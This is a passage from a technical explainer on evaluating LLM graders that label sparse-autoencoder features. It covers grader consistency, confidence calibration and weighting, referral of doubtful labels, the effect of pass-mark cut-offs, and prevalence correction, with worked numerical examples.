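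The flips would probably be concentrated in topics where the definition of safety is unclear. Larsen found a similar pattern in the refusals of Llama 3.1 8B, which answered each request under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Fewer than 16 of the 20 answers received the same label for 89% of the copyright requests, and for none of the 15 self-harm requests. A feature grader may be similarly inconsistent about copyright, which the DeepSeek prompt neither included in safety nor excluded from it.

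A study could measure how consistently its grader answers by sending it 500 randomly chosen features ten times each and reporting how many times it answered yes for each feature. If the grader labels features in batches, each repeat has to use the same batches in the same order, since other features in the prompt may affect the answer. The researchers would also need to turn off caching where the service allows it. Otherwise they may count stored copies of one answer as ten separate answers.

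## Asking the grader how sure it is: confidence and weighting

Sampling a grader ten times can show how close its decision was, but it costs ten times as much as a single call. Asking the grader to state its confidence adds only a few tokens. Researchers can then give low-confidence labels less weight or have people check them. Both uses assume that confidence tends to be lower when the grader is wrong. The evidence for this comes from graders that marked students' answers, compared chatbot replies or scored reasoning tasks, not from graders of features.

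### Three measures of confidence

Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, tested seven open-weight models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters. Each grader received a question, a student's answer and one requirement from the marking scheme, and judged whether the answer met it. The data included about 22,800 such cases, from long chemistry answers (RiceChem) and short science answers (SciEntsBank and Beetle). The study measured confidence in three ways:

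- **Stated confidence.** The grader writes a whole number c from 1 to 10 along with its verdict. The program converts it to (c − 1) / 9, so an 8 becomes 0.78.
- **Token probability.** The program looks at the 20 most probable tokens for the verdict and adds up the probabilities of all spellings of the chosen answer, such as "yes" and "Yes".
- **Agreement.** The grader answers five times with sampled decoding. The majority answer becomes the verdict, and its share of the five answers (0.6, 0.8 or 1) becomes the confidence.

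A coarser option is to let the grader answer "uncertain". *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) describes graders that label an answer incorrect (0), uncertain (0.5) or correct (1). This 0.5 is ambiguous in the same way as a soft score of 0.5.

### Expected calibration error

To measure calibration, researchers usually sort judgements into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of judgements in each bin:

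ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of judgements in bin b, and n is the total. Suppose a grader labels 100 features. It assigns a confidence of 0.95 to 60 labels, of which 48 are right (0.80), and a confidence of 0.75 to the other 40, of which 28 are right (0.70). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used ten bins of equal width. The table shows their results averaged over the three datasets. The AUC is the probability that a right judgement has higher confidence than a wrong one.

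| Measure | Calls | ECE, three smaller models | ECE, four larger models | AUC, four larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.197 | 0.142 | 0.63 |
| Token probability | 1 | 0.226 | 0.242 | 0.64 |
| Agreement of five | 5 | 0.240 | 0.221 | 0.55 |

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE on every dataset, for both smaller and larger models. The best grader, GPT-OSS-120B, had an ECE of 0.100, and changing how long it reasoned made hardly any difference.

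### Why stated confidence did best

Nearly 90% of the five-answer votes were unanimous, which gave them a confidence of 1. Average confidence was therefore 0.97, but the majority answers were right only about 74% of the time. This difference of 0.23 accounts for almost all of the expected calibration error (ECE) for agreement. The graders usually repeated their mistakes, so agreement among a grader's five answers was poor evidence that the majority answer was right.

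The paper suggests that agreement did worse partly because it has few possible values. But three values would be enough if unanimous answers were nearly always right. Stated confidence probably did better mainly because it was lower than agreement. GPT-OSS-120B's stated confidences clustered between 0.7 and 0.9, closer to its accuracy of 74% to 79%.

A confidence measure can have a lower ECE without being better at finding mistakes. Token probability had the worst ECE for the larger models but a slightly higher AUC than stated confidence. All the AUCs in the table are low. Even the best runs on SciEntsBank could keep the error rate at or below 5% only for their most confident 11% to 20% of judgements.

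Confidences also cluster near the top of the scale. Of all the stated confidences and token probabilities, 86% were above 0.8 and fewer than 1% were below 0.2. A cut-off of 0.5 would therefore flag very few judgements as doubtful. It is better to base the cut-off on the grader's own distribution, such as by flagging the lowest tenth, although this may be impossible if most judgements share one value.

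### Do the studies of overconfidence disagree?

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) seem to reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had 14 graders pick the correct reply in each of 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark in which one reply is correct and the other is subtly wrong. GPT-4o chose correctly only half the time, and its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.39.

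But their comparison of measures mostly agrees with the results on student answers. For nine of the 14 graders, stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among ten sampled answers. Three of the five exceptions were DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models trained on its output. The papers emphasise different findings, but these are compatible, because stated confidence can be the best of three measures and still be much too high. JudgeBench is also harder, and a grader whose confidence stays high when its accuracy drops will have a larger ECE.

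The most extreme results are hard to interpret. Mistral-Nemo chose correctly only 20% of the time, although guessing should give 50%, and the paper does not explain why. The scoring may have counted unreadable answers as wrong, or required the grader to make the same choice with the replies in both orders. Either rule would make the grader look more overconfident than it was about individual choices.

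High confidence can still be informative on this benchmark. GPT-4.1 was right 83% of the time when its stated confidence was above 90%, but only about 54% of the time when its stated confidence was between 85% and 90%. (The published figures also include any confidences near zero, which were presumably rare.) A few points near the top of the scale can therefore matter more than the rest of the scale.

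Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, studied something else: whether models act on their confidence. Ten models could answer a question or abstain. The prompt promised one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence c should expect c − λ(1 − c) points from answering, so it should answer only if

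c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 10, this cut-off is 0.91. But the models answered almost every question even when the penalty was high, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made little difference.

The researchers then applied the cut-off to the stated confidences themselves. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, this improved the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more, but every score was still negative, so the models would have done better by always abstaining. Their confidence was too high for the cut-off to reject enough wrong answers. The cut-off also helped on GPQA Diamond, which was easier for these models, and nine of the ten had a positive average score across all penalties.

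These models were answering questions, not grading, but the result suggests that a grader told to leave a label blank when unsure may label everything anyway. It is safer to collect a label and a confidence for every feature and apply the cut-off in code.

A grader's confidence can also predict its errors on one task but not on another. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one grader's confidence had almost no correlation with the size of its errors on a set of essays (Spearman −0.03), while on another dataset errors fell steeply as confidence rose, once one criterion was left out. Checking a grader's calibration on student answers therefore cannot replace testing it on hand-labelled features.

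### Weighting scores by confidence

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems from Meta, uses the grader's stated confidence as a weight. For 528 of the problems, the grader scores a reply separately on each requirement in a rubric, which typically has six. For each one, it gives an explanation, a score from 0 to 1 and a confidence from 0 ("a guess") to 1 ("fully certain").

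The usual formula for a weighted mean is

weighted mean = Σ cᵢsᵢ / Σ cᵢ

where sᵢ is the score for requirement i and cᵢ is the confidence. Suppose the scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, with confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. The plain mean is 0.55, and the weighted mean is (0.81 + 0.72 + 0.15 + 0.10) / 2.8 = 0.64. Weighting raises the result because the grader is surer of its high scores. In general, the change equals the covariance of confidence and score divided by the average confidence, here 0.06 / 0.7, or about 0.09.

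Unequal weights also make the mean depend on fewer scores. The effective sample size measures this:

effective sample size = (Σ cᵢ)² / Σ cᵢ²

In the example, the effective sample size is 2.8² / 2.12 = 3.7. If all four scores are equally noisy, their weighted mean is about as noisy as a plain mean of 3.7 scores.

The formula printed in *GIM*, which the paper also calls a confidence-weighted mean, divides by the number of requirements instead of the sum of the confidences. In the example, this gives 1.78 / 4 = 0.445. Under this formula, lower confidence can reduce a reply's score but never raise it. A reply that fully meets every requirement scores 0.8 if the grader's confidence is 0.8 each time, while a reply that meets none scores 0 at any confidence.

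This could make a cautious grader look strict. The five graders that Patel and colleagues used differed by up to 8.2 percentage points in average leniency, and some of that difference may have come from their confidences. The benchmark corrects for each grader's leniency, and the graders ranked the tested models almost identically, so this probably has little effect on its rankings. A study that used the same formula to decide which features pass a fixed cut-off would not be protected in this way.

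### When weighting helps and when it biases

Weighting helps when several scores measure the same thing and some are much noisier than others. Suppose two graders rate how closely feature 2,041, which is about maximum permitted amounts, relates to safety. One has seen 20 passages and returns 0.5, with a typical error of 0.05. The other has seen only the word "limits" and returns 0.9, with a typical error of 0.2. If the errors are independent and neither grader is systematically too high or low, the best weights are proportional to 1 / error², here 400 and 25. The weighted mean is then 0.52, while the plain mean is 0.70. Using stated confidences of 0.95 and 0.2 as the weights would give 0.57, which is better than the plain mean but still gives the poorly informed grader too much influence.

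Weighting scores by confidence biases an average across different items when the grader's confidence depends on its answer. Suppose a grader correctly labels 100 of 1,000 features as safety-related, with a confidence of 0.7, and correctly labels the other 900 as unrelated, with a confidence of 0.95. The true share of safety-related features is 10%, but the weighted share is 70 / (70 + 855), or 7.6%. The weights cause all of this error. The effective sample size is 993, so close to 1,000 that checking it wouldn't reveal the bias.

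Rubrics have a similar problem. Weighting by confidence reduces the influence of the most important requirement if it is also the hardest to judge. In that case, the weights should reflect each requirement's importance, which the grader's confidence does not measure.

Weighting votes by confidence sometimes changes almost nothing. When Tian and colleagues combined the votes of several graders, majority voting and confidence-weighted voting each chose the right reply in 80% of pairs. When all the graders report high confidence, their votes get nearly equal weight. For example, if eight graders choose reply A with a confidence of 0.85 and six choose reply B with 0.95, A still wins by 6.8 to 5.7.

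They also had one model read all the graders' verdicts, confidences and reasons before making a final choice. Accuracy rose to 86% when Qwen3-235B made the choice but fell to 50% when GPT-4o did. The reasons seem to contain useful information that the confidence numbers do not, but only some models can use it.

### Referring doubtful items

Weighting reduces a wrong label's influence but leaves it in the data, while referral gives a person or another model a chance to correct it. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) tested referral from small models to larger ones at Khan Academy, an education non-profit. The graders made 2,100 judgements about whether students had shown they understood a mathematical idea. Three experts also made each judgement, and their majority served as the right answer.

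The small models gave a reason, a verdict and then the probability, from 0 to 100, that the verdict was correct. If that probability was below a cut-off, the program instead used the verdict of a larger model from the same company. Burleigh chose the cheapest cut-off that kept kappa within 0.02 of the larger model's. If no cut-off did, Burleigh chose the one with the highest kappa.

| Small model | Different confidence values | AUC | Judgements referred | Kappa alone | Kappa with referral | Kappa, larger model alone |
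|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 0.86 | 7% | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 36 | 0.76 | 47% | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 | 0.68 | 13% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Claude Haiku's confidence was much more informative than the confidence of the graders in Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues' study. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Burleigh included only criteria on which the experts agreed well, so the gap could have several causes. Referring only Haiku's low-confidence judgements to the larger model cost 76% less than using the larger model for everything. GPT-5.4 nano was underconfident, so the program referred nearly half of that model's judgements. Gemini gave only three different confidence values, which left few possible cut-offs for referral.

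Sending the doubtful items to people could work better than sending them to a larger model, because the larger models also had difficulty with them. On the 139 judgements that Haiku referred, kappa was 0.21 for Haiku and 0.47 for Claude Opus 4.6. But the experts often disagreed about difficult cases too. When they were unanimous, Haiku's average confidence was 0.91 and its AUC was 0.88. When they were split, these fell to 0.83 and 0.62. One person's opinion may not settle such a case. If several people disagree about whether a feature is safety-related, the definition may need rewriting. Patel and colleagues used low confidence as a sign of this, and rewrote rubric requirements that repeatedly made graders unsure.

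How much time people spend grading depends on how many items the program refers to them. DeepSeek labelled 129,130 feature explanations. Referring 7% of them would give people about 9,000 to read, which would take 75 hours at 30 seconds each. Referring 47% would take more than 500 hours.

Referring only the unsure cases to people also misses the grader's confident mistakes. Even on the judgements that Haiku kept, kappa was only 0.83. To estimate how many such mistakes remain, people need to check a random sample of the confident labels as well. Suppose a grader is unsure about 100 of 1,000 features. People label all 100 and find 40 that are safety-related, then label a random 90 of the other 900 and find 6. Each feature in the random sample represents ten, so the estimated total is 40 + 6 × 10 = 100, or 10% of all the features. These weights come from how the researchers drew the sample,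 so they avoid the bias of confidence weights.

### What feature studies do instead

No published interpretability study appears to weight feature labels by the grader's stated confidence. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), for example, grades 1,000 explanations for each type of SAE and gives every feature's score equal weight. Equal weighting makes sense when estimating the average score for a whole SAE, because confidence weights would favour features that are easy to grade.

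Many graders are not asked how confident they are. In *From Input to Output* (2026), the grader judges how well an explanation connects what activates a feature with the feature's effect on the output. It returns a score from 1 to 5, a reason and a label for the type of connection. A score of 3 means the connection is plausible but has weak evidence, so the score mixes the strength of the connection with doubt about it. The prompt would have to separate the two before a confidence field could help.

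*DECODE* comes closest to referral. Researchers label a small set of features by hand, using categories such as "well-explained" and "noisy activation". Classifiers trained on these labels then label the remaining features, and the researchers check cases where the classifiers disagree. The system therefore identifies doubtful cases by classifier disagreement rather than by a number written by a language model.

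## Pass marks of 0.5 and 4 out of 5: how cut-offs change conclusions

Counting the features that have good explanations requires a pass mark. *From Input to Output* sets pass marks for DAFI, a system in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro explains a feature, grades the explanations and revises them for up to ten rounds. Each feature gets three explanations, one each for what activates it, how it affects the model's output, and how the two are connected. After revision, 200 of 250 features from Gemma-2-2B passed on all three, compared with 20 before.

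### What the scores measure

The Output score tests the explanation of the feature's effect. DAFI amplifies the feature in texts that activate it and records how much the raw value of each possible next token rises or falls. The grader then marks which tokens fit the explanation among the 30 that rise most and the 30 that fall most.

Output score = (rises that fit − falls that fit) / all rises

Falls that fit lower the score because the explanation wrongly implies that the feature promotes those tokens. The pass mark is 0.5.

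Suppose amplifying feature 2,041 raises "maximum" by 4, "limit" by 3, "exceed" by 2 and "the" by 1, and lowers "minimum" by 2 and "least" by 1. The explanation is "words about limits". If the grader judges that "maximum", "limit" and "minimum" fit the explanation, the score is (7 − 2) / 10 = 0.5, which passes. If it also accepts "least", the score drops to 0.4, below the pass mark of 0.5.

The Functional score is a rating from 1 to 5 for how well the evidence supports a connection between the text a feature is active on and what it promotes. For example, one feature is active on text about tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu. A 4, the pass mark, means that representative evidence from both sides supports a clear connection. A 5 means that the connection is also specific and free of obvious contradictions.

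The explanation of what activates the feature has to pass a test that doesn't use a grader. DeepSeek writes prompts that should activate the feature and similar ones that should not, and the prediction must hold for at least 80% of each kind.

### Five agreement figures

A second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, regraded the explanations without seeing DeepSeek's scores. Two of the paper's authors also rated 40 features without seeing the scores or each other's ratings.

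| Who agreed, and on what | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, passing the Output score | 87.1% | Not reported |
| Two models, passing the Functional score | 80.4% | Not reported |
| Two researchers, passing the connection | 92.5% | 0.826 |
| DeepSeek and each researcher, passing the connection | 95.0% and 92.5% | Not reported |
| Two researchers, type of connection | 70.0% | 0.576 |

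The models' agreement on which features passed is limited evidence that they judged the explanations similarly, because DeepSeek passed most features. The paper's counts imply that it passed at least 86% on the Output score and at least 80% on the Functional score. A grader that passed everything would have agreed with DeepSeek almost as often as GPT-5.6-Sol did. If both models had passed exactly 80% of features on the Functional score, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only 0.39. The Spearman correlations between the models' scores, 0.81 for Output and 0.65 for Functional, are better evidence of similar judgement.

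The 92.5% agreement between the researchers shows that people can apply the pass mark for connections consistently. DeepSeek's agreement with each of them is evidence that its Functional score is valid, and it is stronger evidence than the agreement between models because the 40 features were chosen to include low, middle and high scores. But the sample is small, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 80% to 97%. The raters also wrote the paper, and outsiders might apply the scale differently. The paper reports no comparison between the Output score and human ratings.

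The kappa of 0.576 measures agreement on a different judgement. The researchers labelled each connection Equivalent (the same concept on both sides), Shift (different but related concepts) or Break (no supported connection). Two people can agree that the link between tourism and Malibu is well supported but disagree about whether it is a Shift. The kappa implies that the researchers would agree by chance 29% of the time. That figure would be at least 33% if they had used the three labels in the same proportions as each other, so they must have used them at different rates.

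The paper found that 70.7% of features have different meanings on the two sides. That figure depends on these labels, which a language model assigned and the authors reviewed, so high agreement on passing does not make it reliable.

### Moving the pass marks

*From Input to Output* also reports how many of the 250 features would pass all three tests if the pass marks were different. Each row changes one mark and keeps the others at their usual values.

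| Pass mark | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Usual marks | 8.0% | 80.0% |
| Output score 0.4 | 11.2% | 80.8% |
| Output score 0.6 | 4.4% | 62.8% |
| Functional score 3 | 10.4% | 80.0% |
| Functional score 5 | 3.2% | 16.4% |
| Activation tests 90% | 6.4% | 49.6% |

Revision raised the pass rate in all 27 combinations of pass marks that the researchers tried, so the conclusion that revision helps does not depend on the cut-off. The size of the gain ranged from 6.4 to 72 percentage points, depending on the combination.

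The usual pass marks give the largest gain, probably because DAFI stops revising a feature once it passes. Of the 200 features that passed, 159 had a Functional score of exactly 4. Forty-three features, some probably among those 159, passed with an Output mark of 0.5 but not with 0.6. The two models' Output scores differed by 0.13 on average, so a different grader could easily have failed some of these 43. But 62.8% probably underestimates what DAFI could achieve with a mark of 0.6, since it would have kept revising.

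### A cut-off that decides the winner

Suppose a grader scores five features from each of two SAEs:

- SAE A: 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.9, 0.9
- SAE B: 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.1

| Measure | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate at 0.4 | 100% | 80% |
| Pass rate at 0.5 | 40% | 80% |
| Pass rate at 0.6 | 40% | 0% |
| Mean score | 0.63 | 0.46 |

A has a higher pass rate than B at every cut-off between 0.1 and 0.9, except those above 0.45 and up to 0.55, where B's is higher. When scores run from 0 to 1, the mean score equals the pass rate averaged over all possible cut-offs, which is why A has the higher mean.

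The pass rate is the better measure if a feature is useless below some known quality, which can then serve as the pass mark. Without such a standard, the mean score avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but using it means assuming that a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as one from 0.5 to 0.6.

A pass rate also hides changes that do not cross the cut-off. If B's four scores of 0.55 rose to 0.95, its pass rate at 0.5 would still be 80%. Cole (2026) tested this in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, using a grader that judged answers to maths and science problems on seven criteria. Cole stretched or compressed the scores around the cut-off in 14 ways. None of these changes showed up in the pass-or-fail verdicts, but all did with three grades. Cole recommends using at least three grades, such as "met", "partially met" and "not met".

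### When 0.5 is the right cut-off

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the standard rule for such decisions, which is to choose the label with the lowest expected cost. If a feature has probability p of being safety-related, a yes has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a wrong yes. A no has an expected cost of p × the cost of a wrong no. Yes is therefore the better choice when

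p ≥ cost of a wrong yes / (cost of a wrong yes + cost of a wrong no)

The cut-off is 0.5 if missing a safety feature and raising a false alarm are equally bad, and 0.2 if missing the feature is four times as bad.

The rule requires p to be a calibrated probability. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) measured what happens when it isn't, using models that either act automatically or refer an item to a person. It counted each review as a loss of 1 and each wrong action as a loss of 10, which makes 0.9 the right cut-off. With a well-calibrated model, this cut-off gave an average loss of 0.25 per item, close to the 0.23 from a cut-off fitted to the data. With a poorly calibrated model, the loss was 0.99, almost the same as having people review everything. Rescaling that model's probabilities reduced the loss to 0.79.

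A score of 0.5 may not be a probability. The Output score, for example, is a ratio and can be negative. The earlier safety score of 0.5 for feature 2,041 reflected a mix of passages, not a 50% chance that the feature was safety-related.

Graders also use the same scale differently. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two GPT-OSS models spread their scores for mathematical solutions from 1 to 10, while two Qwen models mostly gave scores near 10. A cut-off of 8 would pass nearly every solution graded by the Qwen models but would be demanding with the GPT-OSS models.

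The choice of scale also affects how closely models' ratings match human ones. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared models' toxicity ratings with human ratings, using a range of prompts and models. After conversion to a seven-point scale, the average rating was off by more than 0.2 points in 13% of the designs that used a scale from 0 to 1, and in 73% of those that used −3 to 3. Researchers therefore can't assume that the midpoints of different scales are equivalent.

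### Scores exactly on the line

Written scores tend to cluster on a few values, so many can fall exactly on the cut-off. DAFI counts a Functional score of at least 4 as a pass. If the rule were above 4, only a 5 would pass, and the pass rate after revision would drop from 80% to 16.4%.

*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) shows that the treatment of middle scores can change how graders rank. Five graders scored AI agents' use of software tools as 0, 0.5 or 1, and between 12% and 27% of their verdicts were 0.5. When the researchers converted each 0.5 to a definite verdict, agreement with the reference answers rose by 7 to 13 percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B, which gave 0.5 most often, moved from fourth place to first.

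A score based on few texts has few possible values, even if it looks continuous. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) kept only features with an F1 above 0.9, calculated from five active and five inactive texts. One false alarm gives an F1 of 0.91, which passes, while one missed text gives 0.89, which fails. The cut-off therefore penalises narrow explanations more than broad ones, which may not have been the intention. Luck also matters, because a feature passes only 54% of the time if the grader has a 90% chance of being right about each text.

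### Cut-offs in a rule-based classifier

Cut-offs can change a study's results even when no language model produces the scores. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) uses a rule-based classifier to find "semantic" features, those linked to a coherent group of words. The classifier uses only the weights of the model and the SAE. A feature counts as semantic only if it passes a cut-off on each of three measures: how similar the ten tokens it promotes most are in spelling, how similar they are in the model's internal representation, and how strongly the feature's effect is concentrated on a few tokens.

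The measures have no natural gap between high and low values. After inspecting features by hand, Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median for one layer and applied it to all layers. They also ran the classifier on the input tokens that a feature responds to. The table shows the average share of features that pass when all three cut-offs become stricter together.

| Cut-off percentile | Promoted tokens, Gemma-2-9B | Promoted tokens, Llama 3.1 8B | Recognised tokens, Gemma-2-2B | Recognised tokens, Gemma-2-9B |
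|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50.5% | 33.4% | 48.8% | 44.9% |
| 40 | 33.7% | 25.8% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| 50 (used in the paper) | 25.6% | 20.8% | 24.7% | 25.2% |
| 60 | 18.9% | 15.4% | 13.3% | 17.3% |
| 75 | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.7% | 4.5% |

About a quarter of Gemma-2-9B's features are reported to be semantic, but that figure should be quoted with its cut-off, because a different one could make the share a half or a tenth. For recognised tokens, the smaller Gemma model has the higher pass rate at lenient cut-offs, while the larger one does from the median upwards. The pattern across layers is much more stable. For promoted tokens, the pass rates by layer had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.95 with the original results at every percentile cut-off from 25 to 75.

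### Leaving out the middle

Liu and Deng then compared their classifier with a language-model grader, Llama 3 70B, which was given each feature's top five tokens and answered yes or no to whether they shared one coherent meaning. Agreement was high, with a mean kappa of 0.83. But for each layer tested, the grader judged only 1,000 features that passed all three cut-offs and 1,000 that failed all three. It judged none that passed only one or two, which the classifier also counts as non-semantic. The kappa therefore shows that the classifier separates clear cases well, but not that its cut-offs are in the right place.

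Dropping middle scores can also distort a comparison. If a researcher excluded scores between 0.4 and 0.6 from the invented example, two of SAE A's features would remain and both would pass, while one of SAE B's would remain and it would fail. SAE A would then lead by 100% to 0%, based on three of the ten features. A study that drops a middle band therefore needs to report how many features it dropped from each group.

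People can label the middle band instead. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives the band's limits from the losses assigned to reviews, false alarms and misses, assuming calibrated probabilities and reviewers who make no mistakes. If the loss is 1 for a review, 5 for a false alarm and 20 for a miss, people should review every case with a probability from 0.05 to 0.8. The band is wide because a review has a much smaller loss than either error, and it starts as low as 0.05 because a miss has the largest loss.

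### Choosing a cut-off after seeing the results

In the invented example, a researcher who wanted B to win could choose 0.5 and one who wanted A to win could choose 0.6. Both could defend their choice as a round number. Even without such a preference, a researcher who tries several cut-offs is more likely to report a false finding. If two SAEs are equally good, a standard significance test wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time, but testing five cut-offs and reporting the most favourable result can raise this to as much as 23%.

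Picking the best-performing cut-off also makes a grader look better than it is. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), a study of graders that match database records, includes a table of precision, recall and F1 at the cut-off that gives the highest F1. These figures show what the grader could achieve with an ideal cut-off, but its F1 on new data would probably be lower. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the cut-off on one hand-labelled sample and measuring performance on another.

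### Correcting the share of yeses

Even with a well-chosen cut-off, the share of features labelled yes is usually not the true share. Two error rates determine the difference. Sensitivity is another name for recall, here the share of safety features that the grader finds, and specificity is the share of other features that it labels no. The usual correction comes from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), a paper on medical screening by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen:

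true share = (share labelled yes + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader labels 9% of features as safety-related, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. Correcting for these error rates gives a share of (0.09 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 4.7%. Of 1,000 features, 47 would be safety-related, and the grader would find 42 of them. It would also wrongly label 48 of the other 953, so more than half of its 90 safety-related labels would be wrong. The correction estimates the overall share but doesn't identify the wrong labels.

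DeepSeek's list of safety features in the study by Li and colleagues also covered about 9% of all features. Its error rates are unknown, but if they matched those in the example, the true number of safety features would be about 5,900 instead of 11,470.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the raw share is too high when the true share is below a certain point and too low when it is above. That point is one third with the error rates here, and safety features are probably much rarer, so false alarms are the main concern. The corrected share of 4.7% would rise to 6.9% if the specificity were 0.97 and fall to zero if it were 0.91. Lowering the sensitivity to 0.80 would raise the corrected share only to 5.3%.

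Researchers therefore need a precise estimate of specificity. If people labelled a random 250 features and found the error rates above, the 95% interval for the true share would still run from roughly 1.5% to 8%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which 5.3% of pregnant women tested positive for HIV. The corrected share was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The error was so large mainly because the specificity estimate came from only 32 people.

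The correction can also fail completely. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity from three labels, which pushed three of four corrected shares below zero. In one test in *Catching One in Five* (2026), the grader flagged no defects, so there was nothing to correct.

Comparing two SAEs requires measuring the grader's error rates separately for each, because a grader may judge one SAE's features more accurately than the other's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two graders mark two models' answers to biology questions. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the better model appear 33 points worse with one grader and 22 points worse with the other, which was further from the truth than the uncorrected results. Using separate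 error rates removed the confident wrong answer, but the confidence intervals were too wide to be useful.

### Reporting a range of cut-offs

A study can state one main cut-off, chosen in advance, and also report the pass rate at every plausible alternative. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) does this when it counts how many graders agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. The count is 12, 23, 29 or 33, depending on how much deviation the cut-off allows. A study comparing two SAEs can plot each one's pass rate against the cut-off. If the lines cross, the study can say which SAE leads at which cut-offs, but not that one is better overall.

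Comparing the corrected share of safety features at different cut-offs provides another check. A stricter cut-off lowers the raw share, but the corrected share should stay about the same because the true number of safety features has not changed. Suppose raising the cut-off in the example lowers the sensitivity to 0.60, raises the specificity to 0.99 and reduces the yeses from 9% to 3.8%. The corrected share is still 4.7%. If it had changed by more than its margin of error, at least one of the estimated error rates would probably be wrong for the full set of features.

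## An audit of explanation scores: which pipeline choices move them

Before a grader scores a feature, researchers choose a body of text, passages from it and a model to write the explanation. In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues at ETH Zürich measured how much these choices change the scores. They compared the effects with the score differences between types of SAE, because many studies use the scores to decide which type is easier to interpret.

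### The design

The audit covers Pythia-160M (a small research model) and Apertus-8B (a Swiss multilingual model). Each experiment changed one pipeline choice and used roughly 160 to 270 features per model.

- **Corpus:** the Pile (a mixed collection that was also the SAEs' training text), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or GitHub code. Each corpus also led to a new explanation.
- **Draw:** five random selections of ten passages from the 100 that activated the feature most strongly.
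- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- **Wording:** the original explanation and three paraphrases, all tested on the same passages.
- **SAE architecture:** three designs, called BatchTopK, Matryoshka and standard.

Gemini Flash did all the grading, using simulation, detection, fuzzing and a fourth score called purity. The tests were short; detection, for example, used ten active and ten inactive texts. The number of calls suggests that each score came from a single call.

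Purity comes from Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*. Detection tests whether the explanation predicts activity, while purity tests whether strong activity is a sign of the concept. The grader rates how clearly each text expresses the concept, as 0, 1 or 2. The program drops the texts rated 1, ranks the rest by the feature's real activation and calculates the average precision:

AP = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) × pⱼ

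Here pⱼ and rⱼ are the precision and recall if only the j most strongly activating texts count as yes. Suppose five texts for feature 2,041 have ratings of 2, 0, 2, 0 and 0, from strongest to weakest activation. Precision is 1 at the first text rated 2 and 2/3 at the second, and recall rises by 1/2 at each, so purity is 0.83.

An explanation can score well on simulation but badly on purity. Puri and colleagues describe a neuron whose explanation is about names such as "Bryson" and "Bryony". The explanation scored 0.77 on simulation but almost zero on purity, because the neuron also activates on the word "is" and on some code.

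### Same average, different features

Suppose a researcher scores five features twice, using a different draw of passages each time.

| Feature | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Draw 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.62 |

The average score is the same in both draws, but the two highest-scoring features are A and B in the first and D and A in the second. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is −0.03, so the scores do not reliably distinguish the features.

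Van der Ben and colleagues measure such reshuffling with the Jaccard index, the number of features on both top-k lists divided by the number on at least one. In this example the index is 1/3. They then divide it by k / (2N − k), roughly its value for random lists drawn from N features, to get the lift. With k = 2 and N = 5, the lift is (1/3) / (1/4), or about 1.3, which is little better than chance.

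### What made scores unreliable

The table gives the ICC for each change, first for Pythia and then for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
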